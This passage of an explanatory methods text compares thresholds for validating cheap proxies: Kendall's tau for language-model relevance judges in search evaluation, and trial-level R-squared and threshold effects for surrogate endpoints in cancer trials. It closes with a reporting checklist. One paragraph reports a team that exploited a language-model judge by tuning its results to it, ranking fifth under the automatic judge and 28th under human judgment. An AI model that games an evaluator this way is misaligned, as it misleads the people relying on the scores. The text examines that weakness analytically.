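The 0.9 threshold goes back to work by Ellen Voorhees, who compared rankings based on different people's judgments of which documents were relevant. According to TREC, the average tau between them was 0.938, ranging from 0.841 to 0.996. If changing the judges alters the ranking this much, it makes little sense to require closer agreement from a proxy. This is a sound reason to compare a proxy with human disagreement, but the effect of that disagreement depends on the measure. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) repeated the comparison in another search evaluation. Tau averaged about 0.93 for two measures that consider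 the first 100 results, 0.868 for a measure based on the first ten, and 0.739 for one based on the position of the first relevant result. A threshold of 0.9 would be far too strict for the last of these.

Researchers still use the rule. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) tested Jev, a model built for quick, structured decisions, as a judge of relevance. Its judgments exactly matched the reference judgments for only 53% to 65% of query–document pairs, depending on the collection. On the two collections with system rankings, tau was between 0.90 and 0.93, and the paper concludes that the rankings were equivalent. With 15 and 16 systems, this means four or five pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Under one of the two measures, some of the changes involved systems near the top, and a single threshold for tau does not distinguish these from changes lower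 in the ranking.

A proxy that passes the threshold also isn't necessarily the best option. An automatic grader described in *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* had a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking of 41 question-answering systems, which used three human judges per question. Rankings from a single judge had an average tau of 0.956. The grader put about 33 of the 820 pairs of systems in the wrong order, compared with about 18 for a single judge. Whether the grader is the better choice depends on what a judge costs.

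The threshold's main weakness is that a proxy can meet it by ordering the easy pairs correctly. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) re-examined UMBRELA, a tool that judges relevance with a language model. UMBRELA's ranking of 75 search systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, and the researchers who first reported this had concluded that the tool could replace human judges. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. Anyone claiming to have improved on the best systems needs these comparisons to be right. People had judged only 27 queries, so noise in the human scores probably explains some of the disagreement.

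Clarke and Dietz also showed how a good tau can decline. One team had used language-model judgments to order its results, aiming to exploit the automatic evaluation, and ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human judgment. In a simulation where every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results, tau fell from about 0.85 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. The reordering improved the results as judged by people, but it made UMBRELA much less useful for telling the systems apart.

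Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers assumed. Having few candidates is also a problem. With six, a single swapped pair lowers tau to 0.87, so only a perfect ranking can pass.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with higher stakes. Finding out whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer can take many years, so trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as the time until a tumour grows. Even if patients whose tumours grow later tend to live longer, a drug that delays tumour growth may not extend their lives, because it could also have fatal side effects.

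Researchers therefore validate a surrogate by plotting past trials as points on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival on the other. *Trial-level R-squared* is the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects account for. Each trial corresponds to one pair of scores in a test of an AI proxy.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care proposed cutoffs for judging surrogates in *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011). Under these cutoffs, a surrogate is valid if the correlation is at least 0.85 (an R-squared of 0.72), invalid if it is at most 0.7 (an R-squared of 0.49), and of unclear validity in between. Researchers apply the upper cutoff to the lower end of the confidence interval and the lower cutoff to the upper end, so a small study usually leaves the surrogate's validity unclear.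 The report notes that no threshold is generally accepted as proof.

Other cutoffs are in use. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* accepts a trial-level R-squared of 0.6. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* mentions 0.5 and 0.75 for a different measure of a surrogate's strength, and suggests that the cutoff could depend on cost-effectiveness. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, call the German cutoffs arbitrary but useful. They are more concerned that regulators often have no figure to compare with a cutoff. Of 55 cancer drug approvals that the US Food and Drug Administration based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, 36 had no trial-level study validating the surrogate.

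R-squared is hard to turn into a decision. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a value of 1 is impossible in practice, and that it isn't clear how far below 1 is acceptable. The surrogate threshold effect, which Burzykowski and Buyse proposed in their 2006 paper of the same name, is more practical. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the outcome. Researchers usually find it by drawing a 95% prediction interval around the fitted line and finding where the interval no longer includes zero effect.

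#### A prostate cancer example

*Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (Castro, Paganelli and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to ten trials of prostate cancer treatments with 9,481 patients. The surrogate was the time until the patient died or a scan showed that the cancer had grown. The paper measured effects as hazard ratios, where 0.7 means the event happens at 70% of the rate in the comparison group.

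Trial-level R-squared was 0.78 with one statistical method and 0.65 with another, both medium under the German rules. The threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.83, which means the researchers expect a significant survival benefit if the whole confidence interval for a new drug's effect on the surrogate is below 0.83. For a surrogate hazard ratio of 0.83, their fitted line predicts a hazard ratio for death of about 0.91.

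The published results allow a rough check of the threshold. In five of the ten trials, the interval for the surrogate was entirely below 0.83. Four of those five showed a significant survival benefit, and the fifth just missed it, with a survival interval that ended at 1.00. None of the other five trials showed a significant benefit. This is a good result, but the threshold came from the same ten trials. An eleventh trial, which Castro and colleagues left out because it didn't meet an assumption of their method, showed a survival benefit although its interval for the surrogate extended above the threshold, to 0.87.

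In the leave-one-out analysis, the 95% prediction intervals contained the true survival effect in only eight of the ten trials. Castro and colleagues then removed two outliers, and R-squared rose to 0.92, which counts as high. They had identified these trials by their distance from the fitted relationship, so removing them was almost certain to improve the fit. Six of the remaining eight trials fell inside their prediction intervals, a smaller share than before. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Pfizer.

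#### Objections to the method

Noise can make a useless surrogate look valid. Researchers have proposed using the number of cancers found at a late stage as a surrogate for deaths in cancer screening trials. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials in which screening had no effect on late-stage cancers or deaths. With 20,000 people in each group, a standard regression found a significant relationship between the two in 94% of the sets. This happens because the two measures share noise, as in online experiments, so a group that happens to have more late-stage cancers also tends to have more deaths.

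Four real trials of ovarian cancer screening had produced a correlation of 0.99. When Long and colleagues plotted the uncertainty around each trial's result, three of the four were compatible with no effect on deaths, and the fourth had only 27 deaths. They recommend validating surrogates this way only with models that account for each trial's uncertainty.

Strict rules can also reject good surrogates. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and hazard ratios of 0.7, the threshold-effect method proved the surrogate valid only about 40% of the time, and the correlation method did worse. Both authors work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules, but the difficulty is real.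 According to *EU Joint Clinical Assessment*, European guidance also sets a correlation threshold of 0.85, and rare diseases may never have enough trials to reach it.

Kemp and Prasad also criticize the threshold effect, because researchers may try many thresholds until one works by chance. This objection is fair for studies that search for a cutoff, but weaker when the threshold comes from a single regression specified in advance.

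#### A threshold for AI proxies

The threshold effect is easier to use than a fixed R-squared because it shows a developer when to trust a particular result. It can be adapted to the 20 candidates in the budget example. With a correlation of 0.8 and a target standard deviation of 5 points, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent, one candidate's predicted score must exceed another's by 1.96 × 3 × √2 = 8.3 points before the 95% interval for the true difference excludes zero.

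Only about 14% of pairs would be that far apart. The top two candidates would differ by about 1.8 predicted points on average, so the proxy could almost never show which is better. It could still rule out many weaker candidates. For a decision that is easy to reverse, an 80% interval might be enough, which would require a lead of 5.4 points. IQWiG similarly uses 95% intervals for its strongest conclusions and 80% intervals for weaker ones.

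### What to report

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, distinguishes a correlation between two measurements from evidence that an effect on one predicts an effect on the other. Someone reporting on an AI proxy should likewise say whether the evidence is about single items or whole candidates. They should also give the number of candidates and how many are closely related, the spread of the candidates' target scores, the number of proxies tried, and the cost of both evaluations. Publishing the paired proxy and target scores lets readers calculate measures the report leaves out.

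The table lists what else is needed to support each claim. All the measures should be computed on candidates that were not used to build or choose the proxy.

| Claim | Measure | Uncertainty | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy predicts scores | MAE and signed bias, in points | Interval from resampling candidates | The mean score; a random sample of tasks at the same cost |
| It ranks candidates | Decision accuracy or Kendall's tau, with the average loss per pair | Interval from resampling candidates or model families | Model size; agreement between two runs of the full evaluation |
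| It finds the best candidate | Regret, with top-one accuracy | Range over separate selection decisions | A random choice; the largest model |
| It makes a good shortlist | Regret@k for the length in use | Range over separate selection decisions | k random candidates; the k largest |
| It applies a pass mark | Misses and false alarms, counted separately at a cutoff set in advance | Interval for each rate, with the number of candidates on each side of the mark | Running the full evaluation on every candidate |
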